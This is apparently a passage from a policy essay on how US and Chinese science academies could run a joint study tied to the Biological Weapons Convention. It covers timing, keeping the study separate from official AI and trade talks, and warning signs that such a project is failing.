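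Members of the Biological Weapons Convention must hold their next review conference by the end of 2027. A two-year study that began now would probably finish too late. A glossary or a short joint paper could be ready in time, and the academies could present it at an informal meeting alongside the official sessions. If both governments liked it, they could submit it together as a working paper. China's earlier proposal for a code of conduct shows that Beijing will promote an idea at the convention if it can claim some credit.

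Diplomats could use the findings to accuse the other country of violating the convention, which requires each member country to prevent people on its territory from making biological weapons. If the American committee found that many small American companies skip their checks, a Chinese diplomat could quote the report as evidence that the United States was failing in this duty. An American diplomat could do the same with the Chinese report. Committee members should therefore state in both reports that they are assessing company practice and have reached no view on whether either country complies with the convention. Some officials will ignore this statement, but the scientists will be able to cite it if their findings are misused.

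### The risk of getting too close

Official backing would help CAS obtain permissions and give the reports readers who can act on them. It would also make the study vulnerable to the governments' other disputes.

The AI talks are especially exposed to trade disputes because the same people run both sets of talks. He Lifeng and Bessent also deal with tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths, and United Daily News reported that officials prepared the November round through the trade consultations. If one side walked out over chips, the AI talks could stop too. When Beijing suspended official climate talks in 2022, the academies' sustainability workshops continued, very likely because they were separate from those talks.

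The American academies have their own reason to be cautious, because an administration that has threatened their federal funding might not want their help, or might want to choose the committee in return for its support.

The academies could also ask the presidents to announce the study. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. An announcement there would bring welcome attention and might speed up approvals in Beijing. But it would also make the study depend on relations between the two leaders, and their next quarrel could end it before the committees meet.

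The academies should therefore keep their own funding, timetable and members, and tell both governments about the work without asking either to adopt it. They could brief officials in Washington and Beijing on the same day, once the reports are final. They would have somewhat less influence during the study. I think that is acceptable, because a study that continues through a bad year in US-China relations can still be useful when relations improve.

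### Signs that a project is failing

Joint projects rarely end with an announcement. The dialogue on infectious disease is still listed as in progress, but the last workshop confirmed in public records was in January 2019. A sponsor would want to notice trouble before a project has gone years without a confirmed workshop.

One warning sign is that officials begin to replace the scientists. There was already a rumour in July that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior politicians, to the official AI talks. A powerful official can get things approved, and a single observer from a ministry is no cause for alarm. But if a diplomat replaces a virologist, the committee loses someone who can judge the evidence. The academies should agree at the start that each side will replace any scientist who leaves with another in the same field. If CAS fails twice in a row to do this, the Americans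 should ask who is making the decisions.

Another sign is a text that gets vaguer with each draft. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi both favoured safeguards on AI, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. A scientific committee has to be more specific. If the first draft says that companies should check every customer's identity and the last says that they should "pay attention to customer risk", a company could sign the final text without changing anything. The staff should list the specific recommendations in the first draft and count how many remain in each later one. If fewer than half remain, it would be more honest to publish the national reports without the joint summary.

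Postponements are harder to interpret, because postponed work can still go ahead. The sustainability workshops finished a year late, and the nuclear talks resumed in 1991 after more than two years without a meeting. A delay is ordinary if it comes with a reason and a new date, but if it comes with neither, somebody has usually refused permission and nobody wants to say so. The academies could give themselves 90 days to set a new date. If they missed that deadline, each would continue with its own report, and the sponsor would stop paying for the joint part until a meeting was arranged.
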